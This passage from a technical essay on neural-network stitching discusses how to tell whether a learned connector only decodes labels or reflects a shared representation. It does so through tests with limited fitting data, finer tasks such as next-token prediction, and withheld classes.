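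Another test is to restrict the data used for fitting. Balogh and Jelasity computed direct matches from 100 training images. Their transformer divides each image into 64 patches and adds a class token. The same affine map applies to every token, so 100 images supply 6,500 vectors, many more than the 193 unknowns in each output coordinate.

Training a stitching layer on the task loss with few labelled examples is a poor way to tell label decoding from a shared code. When a sender's classes form tight clusters, a readout can learn the labels from very few examples, as DINOv2's accuracy with 100 labels showed. Success with few examples would rule out senders whose labels are hard to decode, such as deep random networks, but it would not rule out label decoding.

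### Finer tasks

A connector that carries only the label has to carry more information when there are more labels. Almudévar and Ortega proved that if two representations contain the same information about a task, they also contain the same information about any coarser version of it. For example, if they contain the same information about an animal's breed, they contain the same information about whether it is a dog or a cat. The converse is false, since two networks may be equally good at recognising dogs when only one can distinguish a spaniel from a terrier. The finest task is to reconstruct the input, so representations that contain the same information about the input contain the same information about every task.

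Almudévar and Ortega tested this on CIFAR-100, which groups 100 classes into 20 broader ones. Both tests used the same senders, each trained on the 100 classes. Stitching accuracy relative to the receiver's was almost always at least as high on the broad classes as on the narrow ones. The rare exceptions occurred where both scores were close to their maximum, and they attributed these to training noise.

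The theorem is about information and does not necessarily hold for accuracy. Suppose a receiver names the exact class 80% of the time and always chooses the right broad class. A stitched network could also name the exact class 80% of the time but put all its mistakes in the wrong broad class. The penalty would then be zero on the fine task and 20 points on the coarse one. Matching accuracies on a fine task are therefore only a partial guarantee, and comparing full sets of scores is safer.

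Predicting the next token is a very fine-grained task. A choice among 50,000 tokens can carry up to 15.6 bits, compared with 3.3 for ten classes, and a language model also assigns a probability to every other token. To reproduce all these probabilities at the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, a connector would have to get all 768 dimensions right. By the identifiability theorem, the sender's and receiver's representations would then be fully linearly related, so decoding the output would be equivalent to sharing a code.

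In practice, a low prediction loss does not meet this standard. Only a few next tokens are plausible in most contexts, and according to Nielsen and colleagues, this is when models can have similar probabilities but different representations. Multiple-choice benchmarks with four options are also a weak test of a stitched language model, because each answer carries at most two bits, however large the vocabulary. A stronger test would compare the stitched model's logits with the receiver's over varied text. Almudévar and Ortega did not test transformers or language. At earlier layers, the theory again depends on how much the upper layers distort distances.

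### Withheld classes and tasks

The last test is to train the connector on some classes and try it on others. A connector built from a readout and one receiver vector per class has no vector for a class left out of training, but a connector that translates features should still work on that class.

Imagine that both networks represent images by two features, whether the object is an animal and whether it flies. Cats, aeroplanes, lorries and birds then lie at the corners of a parallelogram, and in each network

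$$\text{bird} = \text{cat} + \text{aeroplane} - \text{lorry}.$$

An affine connector that maps the first three classes correctly must also map birds correctly, even if it never trained on a bird. If the sender instead gives birds their own direction, the training images do not determine where the connector maps birds. Success on birds would thus show that the two networks arrange these classes in the same way.

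A connector trained on the task loss learns to avoid the withheld classes, because giving them any probability increases the loss on every training image. Direct matching on the remaining classes avoids this problem. Withholding only one class may not be enough. In a collapsed network, the class means add up to zero once the overall mean is subtracted, so a linear map that places nine of ten centred means correctly also places the tenth correctly. If two classes are withheld, the other eight fix only the sum of the two missing means.

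Balogh and Jelasity, like Almudévar and Ortega, trained and tested their connectors on the same classes, so their results do not answer this question. Withheld tasks have been tested more. Merullo and colleagues trained their image-to-language map only on captions and also tested it on question answering, but those scores were a weak measure of transfer. The label-free connectors of Mai and colleagues are a better example because they had never trained on the classification task used to test them. Success on that task shows that the connector transfers information useful beyond its training objective. It does not show that the connector would map a new class to the right place, because the readout that named the classes had labelled examples of all of them.
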